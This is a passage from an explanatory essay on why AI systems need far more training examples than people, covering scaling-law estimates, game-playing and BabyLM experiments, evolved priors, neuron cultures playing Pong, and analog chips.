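| 20 times as many (Patel's brain) | 1/4.5 |
| 100 times as many | 1/6.0 |
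| 1,000 times as many | 1/7.3 |
| Unlimited | 1/8.5 |

A model that needed 100 trillion tokens would still need about 12 trillion even with unlimited weights, which is 60,000 times Patel's figure for a person. If the formula is right, model size can't explain most of the gap.

The result is less certain than the algebra because it assumes that the developer started at the best balance between weights and text. Many developers train a small model on extra text because a small model is cheaper to use, and such models gain more from added weights. For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, the published constants give a saving of about 55 times instead of 8.5.

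Patel also thinks other constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. The saving would always be finite, but its size depends heavily on β. A 2024 reanalysis of the Chinchilla data by Besiroglu and colleagues put both exponents slightly above a third, which lowers the saving to a factor of about 7. If both were 0.1, it would be a factor of 1,024. No fit to the Chinchilla data gives exponents close to 0.1, but those models had at most about 16 billion weights and 500 billion training tokens. Applying the formula to a brain-sized network extends the curve thousands of times beyond the evidence.

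The formula also assumes that every token is new. Training on the same text up to about four times reduces the error almost as much as training on an equal total amount of new text, so developers could use less text than the formula predicts by repeating it.

The most serious problem with the calculation is that it holds a model's error at predicting text constant, and people don't reach that error. By 2022, language models were already better than people at predicting the next token. A person who has heard or read 200 million words can reason, hold a conversation and learn a trade, but still predicts internet text poorly. So Patel's calculation shows that adding weights alone won't let this kind of training reach today's low error with the number of words a person encounters. It doesn't show how much text a very large model would need to reason as well as a person, and it can't set a limit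 for a different way of learning.

### Better text and better learners

It is hard to tell whether models are becoming more sample-efficient. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the computing needed to do equally well on a set of fairly easy tests by a factor of 12, and better models and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7.

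These are savings in computing, so they overstate the savings in examples. If a developer reduces the number of weights and the amount of text in the same proportion, using 3.7 times less computing means using only about 1.9 times less text. That reduction over six years is very small compared with a ratio in the thousands. However, the experiments were small, and private methods may have improved more than public ones.

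*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the prediction error that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same private computer code. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A developer can get such a drop from more weights, more text, better-chosen text or a training method that learns more from each token. Each model's error and date aren't enough to tell these causes apart, so the acceleration isn't yet evidence that models need fewer examples.

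Patel's forecasts changed in autumn 2026, and by November Patel expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, mainly because AI systems would soon do AI research themselves. That forecast doesn't require current models to learn as efficiently as people, and Patel didn't claim they do. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still called people's rapid mastery of unfamiliar video games one of the key differences between people and current AI.

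### Giving people and machines the same new task

Video games allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can measure how long people and programs practise. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, first learned from 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play. By one estimate, it then played against itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years. A person can become competitive in less than a year.

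A digital learner can master simpler games with no more practice than a person. Wang and colleagues' EfficientZero V2 (2024) played 26 Atari games for about two hours each. The human testers whose scores researchers use for comparison practiced for roughly as long. The program beat the testers on 15 of the 26 games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the testers score 1, its median score across the games was 1.29.

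The testers had a lifetime of experience with objects, ladders and enemies, and the program had none, so this is an impressive result. It also counts against blaming rounded numbers for the gap, since the program used them too. But the program failed badly at some games. In Private Eye, a detective game that rewards the player only after a long search, it scored 100 points, while the testers scored about 70,000.

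Language models can be compared with people as learners that already know a lot. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, Han and McClelland invented a ranking of five famous people by skill at chess, such as one with Lincoln above Einstein and Einstein above Kennedy. They taught it to 72 people and three language models with around 70 billion weights each. In training, the learners judged only eight statements as true or false, all about neighbours in the ranking. They were then tested on every pair, including reversed statements and pairs they had never seen together.

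The models learned in two ways. For fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model further on the examples, which changed its weights. For in-context learning, they put the examples and correct answers in the model's input without changing its weights.

| Learner | Repetitions to pass 90% on the eight statements | Accuracy on the full test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 86–90% |
| Models, fine-tuned | 35 | 73–79% |
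| Models, in context | within 2 | below people |

Accuracy differed between rankings that put Einstein above Elvis Presley, as most people would expect, and rankings that put him below. The fine-tuned models eventually got all eight statements right, but they did no better than guessing when the statements were reversed. For example, a model could learn that Lincoln is better than Einstein and still do no better than chance when asked whether Einstein is worse than Lincoln.

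So the same models needed either three and a half times as many repetitions as people or about a fifth as many, depending on how the models learned. Neither ratio is close to a million. The fine-tuning figure also depends on settings that the researchers chose after a brief search, and other settings might have worked faster. Each repetition changed the model's weights only once, whereas a person could learn from every statement. The comparison also favours people because Han and McClelland excluded from the test results the 18 people who hadn't learned the statements well enough.

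The larger difference was in what the learners did with the examples. Many of the people reported working out the whole ranking in their heads without being told to, and those people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the others. One of the models hadn't formed the ranking unprompted, but it answered almost perfectly when Han and McClelland gave it the finished ranking in its input. They tested models from 2024 and earlier, so newer ones may do better.

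Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?*, compared people and programs with mice. An earlier study had let mice explore a branching maze in the dark, with water at one end point. Guimarães's team built a virtual copy in which people could see only one and a half tiles ahead and weren't told where the reward was. In an hour, people collected an average of 16.4 rewards and mice collected 18.6. Some people scored lower because they followed the wall, a method they already knew for solving mazes.

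The researchers then tried two programs. One was a deep Q-network, which learns by trial and error which move earns the most reward, and the other was OpenAI's o1-mini, a language model from 2024. Given only what was immediately around them, neither found any rewards. The researchers then gave them their coordinates and direction as well, because animals can keep track of these from their own movements. The Q-network learned the best route, which many of the people hadn't, but it needed 100,000 steps. A person moving without a break at the permitted speed would cover at most 5,400 tiles in an hour, so the program took at least 18 times as many steps. The language model found a few rewards in 600 steps before it reached the limit of text it could take in, fewer than people and mice had found on average in a similar time.

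Guimarães and colleagues note that a program with built-in knowledge of grids could solve this maze easily. An example is Dyna, a method from 1991 that builds a model of its surroundings and practises inside it. The 18-fold difference therefore applies to one simple learning method and isn't representative of digital computers in general.

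## What explains the difference in examples needed

The digital learners in those comparisons needed very different amounts of practice. In Han and McClelland's ranking task, the same language models needed far fewer repetitions when the examples were in their input than when training changed their weights. Rounding can't explain that difference, because the models round in the same way in both cases.

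Digital representation could still explain part of the gap between the best digital learner and a person in the number of examples needed. Researchers can test this by keeping the number format fixed and changing something else, such as the learner's starting assumptions or how it practises. If that change closes the gap on a task, the number format did not cause the gap on that task.

Results on Atari games show how much such changes can help. In *EfficientZero V2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare the program of that name with eight others that also had about two hours with each game. EfficientZero V2 had a median score of 1.29, while the weakest program had 0.14. All nine ran on digital hardware, so the ninefold difference came from how they learned.

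### People without their usual assumptions

People starting a new video game already expect ladders to be for climbing and spikes to hurt. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such expectations help by altering a game so that players couldn't rely on them. In the original game, the player has to climb through several platforms, fetch a key and open a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. Most of the altered versions kept the layout and rules and changed only how things looked. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

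| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects are plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Dangers look like treats, and useful things look dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Same as the fourth row, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
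| Plain blocks sit among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues are gone | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly all the players reached the key before the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of 120 did, because they couldn't tell from the screen that one block would open another. The blocks still stood out from the background, so players knew where to look. Adding decoys removed that clue as well, and players took even longer.

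People took about eleven times as long on the last version, and their movements became almost random. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the game.

Dubey and colleagues also trained a program on a smaller game. People finished it with about 3,000 key presses, while the program needed about 4 million. When new textures hid what the objects were, people needed 6,500 key presses, but the program's total hardly changed because it had no prior knowledge of ladders or monsters.

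Assumptions explain part of people's speed, but this experiment leaves much of the gap unexplained. If people became eleven times slower at the smaller game, they would need about 33,000 key presses, still 120 times fewer than the program. But players could still use a lot of what they knew, even in the hardest version. The arrow keys moved the figure as usual, things fell downwards, and players knew that games have goals. The researchers also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, which they themselves found extremely hard to finish, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. Nobody can remove everything an adult knows, so this kind of experiment can't measure how fast a person would learn without prior knowledge.

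Assumptions can also mislead people. In another of their games, 30 people walked straight to a princess and missed the rewards hidden in empty space, because reaching her ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Giving a program the right assumptions

The reverse experiment is to give a program the kind of assumptions people have. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes such a program, called EMPA. The researchers built in the assumptions that a game contains several kinds of object, that things happen only when objects touch, and that a player wins or loses when no objects of a certain kind are left. They also built in 14 kinds of effect that contact can have, such as one object destroying the other or picking it up.

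EMPA then works out the rules of a new game with Bayes' rule:

```
P(rules | what happened)  ∝  P(what happened | rules) × P(rules)
```

The last term is the prior. EMPA treats all the sets of rules it can describe as equally likely, so its advantage comes from how few it can describe. A game with ten kinds of object has more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets of rules, or about 2¹²⁵, which is few enough that 125 yes-or-no observations could identify the right one if each ruled out half of those remaining. EMPA also assumes that the same contact always has the same effect, so dying once on a red block is enough to learn that red blocks kill.

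Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, with 20 people playing each one. Every object appeared as a coloured block, so people couldn't recognise a key or a monster by sight. The researchers scored each learner on how many levels it completed and how few moves it took. EMPA's score was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and it did better than people on about two-thirds of them.

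They also tested DDQN, a standard deep-learning program that starts without any of these assumptions. It was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game based on Zelda, where the player fetches a key while avoiding monsters, people and EMPA could finish all the levels within 500 moves. DDQN took 100,000 moves to complete four levels and hadn't completed the fifth after a million.

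On these games, changing the method closed a 100- to 10,000-fold gap in the examples needed, even though the computer still rounded its numbers. Good assumptions weren't enough on their own. EMPA also seeks out objects it hasn't touched and plans long sequences of moves to reach them. When the researchers replaced this with random exploration, EMPA failed badly at games where a player must do several things in order before anything good happens.

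But EMPA had some large advantages. It received a list of the objects and their positions, whereas people had to pick them out on a screen. The game also paused while EMPA chose each move but kept running while people thought. Above all, the researchers wrote EMPA's possible rules in the same language that defines the games, so the correct rules were almost always among those it could consider. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work as well when that language fits the task less closely.

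Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum had a similar success with handwriting in 2015. Their program treats a character as a series of pen strokes made of smaller, reusable parts. It was given one example of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 that someone else had written. It made mistakes 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people and 13.5% for a standard deep network. Before it was given that one example, the program had already been trained on how people draw the characters of 30 other alphabets. Adults have also had years of practice with writing.

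People who understood the task chose the assumptions built into each program. EMPA can't read handwriting, and Lake's program can't play a video game. A child learns to do both, along with talking and tying shoelaces, without anyone programming in a description of each task.

### Imagined practice

A program can do without hand-written rules if it learns a model of the game for itself and practises inside it. EfficientZero V2 works roughly like this:

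1. One network turns the screen into a compact list of numbers.
2. A second network predicts, for any move, what that list will be next and how much reward will follow.
3. Before each real move, the program tries out various sequences of moves in this learned model and picks the most promising.
4. The real result corrects the model, and training makes the program more likely to choose the moves its search preferred.

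EfficientZero V2 also learns more than once from the same experience. It plays badly early in training, so a recording from that time makes a good position look worse than it is. The system later returns to the recording and uses its model to predict what would happen from that position if it played as well as it does now.

The results are uneven. In Asterix, the program scored 61,810 and the human testers about 8,500. But the program scored zero in Freeway, one of the 11 games it lost, where the player has to get a chicken across a busy road. Imagined practice can improve on a success the program has already had, but it helps little if random play never reaches a reward. People can use what they already know about roads to work out what to do.

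Danijar Hafner and colleagues' DreamerV3 (2023) applies the same idea differently, by training the part that chooses moves on short imagined sequences. It was the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft without seeing any human play. Its successor, Dreamer 4 (2025), learned to find them from about 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the game during training. It still learned most of what the controls do when only 100 of those hours showed which keys the players had pressed. This is much less data than earlier methods needed, but 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time work for a person.

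Imagined practice replaces real experience with computation. In tests on simulated robots, EfficientZero V2 looked at 32 imagined states per search, so 100,000 real moves with one search each would involve 3.2 million imagined states. This is useful when real experience is slow or expensive, but it makes the comparison with people harder to interpret, because nobody knows how much imagined practice a brain does. Brains replay recent experience during rest and sleep, but a person rehearsing a move usually isn't taking in much else.

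### Getting more from the same text

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how well language models can be trained when text is scarce but computing is unlimited. The method repeats the same text many times, uses larger networks, limits their weights to reduce memorisation, and averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. With 200 million tokens, it performs as well as the usual method would with 5.17 times as much text. That figure is an extrapolation to unlimited computing from a curve fitted to the networks that were trained. A single network an eighth the size of the combined networks can keep 83% of the gain from averaging. When mathematical text was added late in training, the method needed 17.5 times less of it.

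These savings required no change in how computers store numbers. They are still small compared with the difference in the amount of language used, as a model reads thousands of times as many words as a person hears.

Another approach is to train a network on other kinds of patterns before training it on text. Lee and colleagues (2026) used patterns from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. The network then learned from text up to 1.6 times as fast. Beinborn (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, tested automata, music and artificial grammars. All three lowered the model's error at predicting text, but they didn't reliably improve its performance on tests of language, and extra text was a more efficient use of training. Learning general patterns first seems to help a language model, but much less than EMPA's assumptions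 helped in games built to fit them.

### Language models with a child's supply of words

The BabyLM Challenge directly tests what a digital learner can do with a human amount of language. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on models trained on at most 100 million words, for up to ten passes. On BLiMP, a test of identifying the grammatical sentence in a pair, some did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights trained on trillions of tokens. So most of the extra text seems unnecessary for learning this kind of grammar.

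Other abilities are much further behind. The 2025 entries scored below people on GLUE, which tests understanding. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reported that the top score in the 100-million-word category on a test of basic world knowledge was 59.54%, where guessing gives 50%. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reported that the best English score on BLiMP with about that much text was 80.75% in May 2026.

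The gap is clearest in the category for 10 million words. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading entries as of September 2026, including the top two, which the team's own automated research system built. The ten scored 67% to 73% on BLiMP. They scored 36% to 41% on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing gives 37.5%. On a test of where an object is after several moves, they scored 17% to 29%, and guessing among the five answers in the 2025 version would give 20%. By Frank's lower estimate, a child has heard 10 million words by the age of eight, and an eight-year-old can certainly say where a key is after someone moves it from a drawer to a box.

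Yang and colleagues use much the same example to explain one cause of the problem. If a model has often read "key" near "drawer", it can guess "drawer" without following the story, and that guess is good enough in most sentences, so training to predict words does little to teach the model to track objects. Hiding the nearby clues during training forces the model to use earlier sentences. Yang and colleagues included this technique in the method behind their best model, although the model's overall score rose only from 42.02 to 42.25.

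The challenge has also tested a popular explanation, that children need fewer examples because adults teach them simple things first. In every round, researchers have tried ordering the training text from easy to hard, and this was again the most common approach in 2025. But *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers the first round, mentions only one case where it made a significant difference, and the best entries in 2025 changed the network's design or its training goal instead.

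The other explanation is that children see what people are talking about. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry trained on both images and text beat the organisers' own models, and the only such entry in 2025 also fell short. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the ready-made image features the organisers supplied may have limited the entries' performance, and captioned photographs leave out touch and movement.

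Networks trained on what children actually hear may match children's learning more closely, at least for vocabulary. A Russian news report by Кузнецова–Фантони (2026), *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*, describes a network that learned from audio recordings of a thousand days of babies' surroundings. Its vocabulary grew at the same rate as children's. A digital network therefore seems able to learn words at a child's pace, though learning words is only part of learning a language.

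### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can learn from examples in their input because their attention layers compare each new token with earlier ones, so an example affects how the network processes everything after it. A model can learn an invented notation this way from one or two examples, as a child who has spent years looking at animals can learn the word "zebra" from one picture.

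A model needs a lot of text to acquire the ability to learn from examples in a prompt. The ability depends partly on induction heads, parts of the attention layers that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. Charpentier and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which induction heads appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. BabyLM entries may be trained on at most a billion words, counting repeats, and the organisers found that these models couldn't reliably learn from examples in a prompt. A child can learn from examples after hearing far fewer words.

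It is also unclear how far such learning can go beyond what a model already knows. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues trained models with up to 5 billion weights on 88 billion tokens of text, from which they had removed everything American schools teach after fifth grade (about age eleven). Using larger models, training further on mathematics problems, and putting examples in the prompt all improved results on primary-school material, but none made a meaningful difference on problems beyond that level.

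Human fifth-graders learn sixth-grade mathematics from a teacher and a textbook. These models had read more than 100 times as much text as an adult hears and reads in a lifetime, by any of the earlier estimates, yet examples alone didn't bring them from fifth-grade to sixth-grade mathematics. Much larger models might do better, and the researchers didn't give these models a year of lessons. Still, the result counts against the idea that rich knowledge automatically makes a learner quick, and suggests that it has to be knowledge the learner can build on.

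### What evolution could have supplied

People may start with better assumptions because evolution has already done some of the learning. On this view, a model's trillions of training tokens should be compared with hundreds of millions of years of animal evolution rather than with one childhood.

Writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold the results of that much training. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, only 1 or 2% of which codes for proteins. The genome actually holds even less, 750 megabytes, because each of its 3 billion letters is one of four and so takes two bits. If the brain has 100 trillion synapses, and each stores the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues estimated, then the synapses hold about 78,000 times as much information as the whole genome, so evolution can't have set them one by one.

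This rules out an inherited table of weights but not a strong prior, because a short rule can shape an enormous number of connections. Dubey and colleagues trained a program whose network detects the same patterns everywhere on the screen, a design that takes very little code to specify. When they made every platform and ladder look different, so that this design no longer helped, the program needed nearly twice as many moves. EMPA's assumptions about objects and contact would also fit easily into 750 megabytes, and they reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of a thousand or more on many games.

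Babies seem to have some assumptions very early. Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that infants as young as two months expect an object to move as a connected whole. Children begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. The earlier an assumption appears in childhood, the more slowly adults played the game when they could not rely on it. That fits the idea that evolution supplies the most general assumptions, although two months is long enough to learn a good deal by looking.

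Patel thinks evolution mostly found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, the measures of error or success that determine what a learner improves. Hunger and pain are simple examples of loss functions. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, whom Patel interviewed, thinks the loss functions matter more than the settings. A baby who finds faces interesting and surprises rewarding will gather much more useful experience than one who moves at random.

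Experiments with programs support part of this. In the smaller game that Dubey and colleagues used, a standard program that earned a reward only at the end did not come close to finishing in 10 million steps. A program that also earned a curiosity reward for encountering things it couldn't yet predict finished in about 4 million. So the right reward can determine whether a program learns a task. But people needed only 3,000 key presses, so most of the gap remains even with this simple kind of curiosity.

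### Known remedies or a missing algorithm

Some people who follow this research think the gap comes mostly from unfair comparisons, such as the one between teenage drivers and driverless cars. They expect known methods to close most of the remaining gap, including practicing in a learned model of the world, reusing data and designing better rewards. Most of these methods use more computing per example, which would explain why developers with plenty of cheap data haven't relied on them.

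The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns, thinks instead that the brain uses a much better algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. Byrnes accepts that a teenager's childhood has to be counted as part of the training. But Byrnes thinks that if a known algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours after an equivalent childhood, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what the driverless-car companies did. Defenders of known methods can answer that a network trained this way would be too large for a car or too expensive to train. That could explain why nobody has built one, but it isn't evidence that one would work.

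The experiments partly support each side. Known methods have matched people's speed on particular kinds of task, which would be surprising if fast learning required something wholly unknown. But EMPA's designers had to supply its assumptions, EfficientZero V2 failed where rewards were rare, and the BabyLM models learned grammar without learning where the key was. No one has combined these methods into a system that learns as many different things as a child does from as little data, so the combination may need an idea nobody has had. Patel's observation that educated people pick up new skills with far less teaching than trained models do also supports Byrnes's side.

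The two views differ most about how much computing is needed. If known methods are enough, learning from fewer examples will probably take more computing than developers use today. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that human-level AI would need only about one gaming graphics card, even for training from scratch. No existing system comes close to that. Since a graphics card is a digital device that rounds its numbers, even Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm wouldn't need continuous hardware.

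## Whether living neurons or analog chips learn more from each example

Better software can close much of the gap between the number of examples computers and brains need to learn some tasks, but hardware could still account for the rest. Biologists have begun to test this using living neurons on electrode chips, and engineers using artificial networks that run on analog circuits.

Brett Kagan, a co-founder of the Australian company Cortical Labs, thinks living cells have the advantage. The company promises "minimal training and a fraction of the energy" on *Cortical Cloud*, a web page offering remote access to its neurons. Kagan told AFP that a machine-learning algorithm needs thousands of samples, while a dog can learn a trick in two or three tries (Medical Xpress, 2022). But a dog has months or years of experience before anyone teaches it the trick. Cells in a dish have none, so they are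 a better test of whether the material itself affects learning.

### Neurons that play Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues connected cultures of living neurons to a simple version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to intercept a moving ball (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). Each culture had up to about a million cells, from mouse embryos or human stem cells. Eight electrodes signaled the ball's position to the cells. The ball's height determined which electrode was used, and its distance determined the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 a second. Software compared the spikes in other regions of the chip and moved the paddle up or down accordingly.

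Hitting the ball had no inherent reward for the cells, so the researchers used predictable input as the reward. After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together for a tenth of a second. After a miss, pulses came at random places and times for four seconds, and the ball restarted in a random direction. The idea comes from active inference, a theory that neurons act to make their input easier to predict.

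The researchers compared the first 5 minutes of each 20-minute session with the last 15. Only the living cultures that received the ball's position kept the ball in play significantly longer in the last 15 minutes. Chips without cells didn't improve, and neither did cultures that moved the paddle without information about the ball. In a second experiment, cultures learned when misses triggered random pulses, but showed no significant improvement when misses were followed by silence or when the ball bounced and play continued.

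The statistical tests show that the improvement was consistent, but not that it was large. The researchers counted more than three hits in a row as a "long rally", which suggests the standard of play was low. The human cells also started out playing worse than the chips with no cells, so part of their gain was recovery from a bad start. The 239 sessions with living cells came from only 20 cultures. The reported p-values, as low as 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, seem to treat every session as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The cultures also seemed to keep none of their improvement from one session to the next.

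Thirty scientists objected to the study's claims of intelligence and sentience in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), which describes a widespread negative reaction among researchers. The neuroscientist Takuya Isomura suggested more narrowly in *Scientific American* that the cells may have responded to some feature of the pulses other than their predictability. Neither objection rules out learning, but Isomura's makes it harder to build a digital learner that receives the same feedback.

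### The cultures against learning algorithms

*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) compared the Pong cultures with three standard algorithms. One was the deep Q-network (DQN), which eventually learned the virtual maze. The other two, A2C and PPO, directly adjust the probability of each move. A culture played about 69 rallies in 20 minutes, so each program got 70. The researchers trained 150 networks with each algorithm and tried three kinds of input: a 40-by-40-pixel image, four numbers for the positions of the ball and paddle, and two numbers for the ball alone.

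The cultures averaged more hits per rally than every algorithm, whatever kind of input it used, and only the cultures' averages rose significantly during play. The algorithms that used images eventually overtook the cultures, after tens of thousands of rallies, more than a hundred times as much practice as the cultures had.

The programs had serious handicaps, which weakens this evidence for living cells. The image version received only the difference between successive frames, which Khajehnejad and colleagues say made all three algorithms noticeably worse. The four-number version also received only differences, which showed how the ball and paddle had just moved but not where they were. The two-number version didn't include the paddle's position, while the cultures' signals tracked the ball relative to the paddle. Neither of the simpler versions had a hidden layer, so those networks could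 only add up their inputs with different weights.

Khajehnejad and colleagues varied settings such as the step size, and the cultures still did better. They didn't test any program that learns a model of the game and practises inside it, as EfficientZero V2 does, though they mention such methods as a way to learn from fewer examples. They also tried a digital program based on active inference, and it learned faster than the standard algorithms. This suggests that the learning method explains at least part of the cultures' advantage.

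### Navigation, robots and Doom

In a better-controlled test, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues at Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, had 26 cultures search for food on a six-by-six grid. A simulated smell indicated whether the food was ahead, to the left, or either to the right or behind, and the culture could go forward, turn left or turn right. The software that turned smells into pulses and spikes into moves stayed fixed during each trial, so any improvement had to come from the cells.

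The researchers tried 1,296 combinations of pulse rate, strength and timing, and found 12 that consistently worked. The table shows how often cultures made the right move in the first and last of five 30-step episodes. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Condition | First episode | Fifth episode |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1% of settings | 39% | 53% |
| Same recordings, with the three moves reassigned | 32% | 29% |
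| Worst 1% of settings | 21% | 16% |

Cultures with the best settings scored 25% more than a DQN over the five episodes and 18% more in a single run of 150 steps. The DQN needed at least four times as many episodes to catch up. With up to 1,000 episodes, it reached about 75% of the maximum score.

Zhou and colleagues tried about 9,500 settings for the DQN, but it had only eight hidden units and learned from each experience once, whereas a DQN normally stores its experiences and reuses them. The task is also so small that a program could learn it by keeping a table of nine numbers, since three smells and three moves allow only 27 possible rules for choosing a move. The researchers left out such programs because they considered them too simple to capture the way neurons learn. That makes sense for a study of neurons, but a fair test of sample efficiency should include the best digital learner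 for the task, even if it is simple.

At the best settings, a 150-step trial with the cultures took 15 to 30 minutes, but finding those settings took more than 4,000 hours of play. Much of the cultures' learning speed came from that search, just as EMPA's came from the assumptions its designers built in. The DQN's settings also came from a long search, so neither the cultures nor the DQN started from nothing.

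In October 2026, Nield reported in *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (2026) that Cortical Labs had used neurons to steer a robot dog to a target on a simple map. Nield describes the technology as not yet particularly fast or efficient, and Zhou and colleagues' energy measurements support this. A typical unit drew 22.7 watts to keep a culture alive and connected, more than a whole human brain uses. They compare this with about 600 watts for a workstation with a graphics card, but a network with eight hidden units could run on a far smaller computer.

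In other experiments, digital software does some of the learning, so it is hard to tell how much the cells contribute. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz trained organoids, tiny pieces of brain tissue grown from mouse stem cells, to balance a virtual pole on a cart. If an organoid hadn't been improving, a reinforcement-learning program chose which of its neurons to stimulate after an attempt, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026). Organoids reached the target 46% of the time when the program chose the neurons and 4.5% of the time with random stimulation. The improvement was gone after 45 minutes of rest. The experiment didn't compare the organoids with a digital learner.

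The same problem affects a 2026 demonstration in which human neurons helped play the shooting game Doom. Its developer, Sean Cole, warned that the software translating spikes into moves could start to learn the game by itself (Buntz, 2026, *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*). But Cole argues in the program's notes (*doom-neuron*) that the cells must be doing the learning, because learning stops completely when random numbers or zeros replace the spikes.

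That test shows only that the spikes carry useful information. A culture that never changed could still pass on information about the screen while the software learned to use it, and cutting off that information would also stop the learning. To show that the cells learn, Cole would need to keep the software fixed, as Zhou and colleagues did, or block the chemical changes that strengthen synapses.

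### Networks on analog chips

An analog chip allows a closer comparison, because engineers know exactly what network they put on it. The chip stores each weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through a component. Applying a voltage to the component produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet on a shared wire add up. If two components have conductances of 2 and 5 microsiemens and receive 0.1 and 0.2 volts, the wire carries 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 microamps. The circuit has multiplied each input by its weight and added the results without moving the weights out of memory. Digital chips use much of their energy moving weights this way.

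Communications of the ACM's *Building a Brain May Mean Going Analog* describes two early devices, a Japanese chip with 36 artificial synapses and an American one with the equivalent of about 400. By 2023, Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM could run a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights across five analog chips. The network got about 9.3% of words wrong on the chips, compared with 7.5% in software, and used an estimated one-fourteenth as much energy as the best comparable digital system. In 2025, a Microsoft team built a small analog computer that uses light, and projected that a larger version would be over 100 times as energy-efficient as a leading graphics chip.

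These savings come at low precision, as Sarpeshkar's analysis would predict. In 2022, Weier Wan and colleagues reported that their analog chip was about as accurate as software with 4-bit weights. Individual components can be more precise. In 2023, Mingyi Rao and colleagues set single components to 2,048 distinguishable levels, which is 11 bits. But in a full network, differences between components, drifting conductances, and errors in converting signals to digital form and back can also reduce accuracy.

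Engineers compensate by adding similar random errors to the weights while they train the network on a digital computer. Training then favours weights that still work when they are slightly wrong. Julian Büchel and colleagues applied this to language models with about 1 billion and 4 billion weights in *Analog Foundation Models* (2025). In simulations of a noisy analog chip, the retrained models did about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. But the models had already learned from trillions of tokens on digital hardware, and adapting them to analog required training on more examples.

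Most analog chips only run networks trained elsewhere, so they can't show whether analog hardware learns faster. In 2018, however, Ambrogio and colleagues trained networks with up to 204,900 weights partly on analog memory and partly in software. On four standard sets of images, the networks became as accurate as ones trained entirely in software. The researchers calculated that a complete chip of this kind would be about 100 times as energy-efficient as the graphics chips of the time.

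None of these chips needed fewer examples than a digital version of the same network. This doesn't prove that none could, because their designers were trying to match digital accuracy with less energy, not to speed up learning. But if continuous weights gave a large advantage, the 2018 experiment should have found higher accuracy from the same images.

### Hinton's case for digital learning

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, argues that digital hardware is the better medium for learning because it allows exact copies. Suppose a thousand copies of a network each read different text. Each copy calculates the slope of its error for every weight, and all the copies then make the same update using the average slopes. Each copy therefore learns from what all thousand have read. This works because a given weight does exactly the same job in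 every copy. A trillion 16-bit weights hold 16 trillion bits. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about a hundred bits, so sharing one full set of weights transfers as many bits as about 160 billion sentences. Many of those bits are redundant, but people have no comparable way to share what they know.

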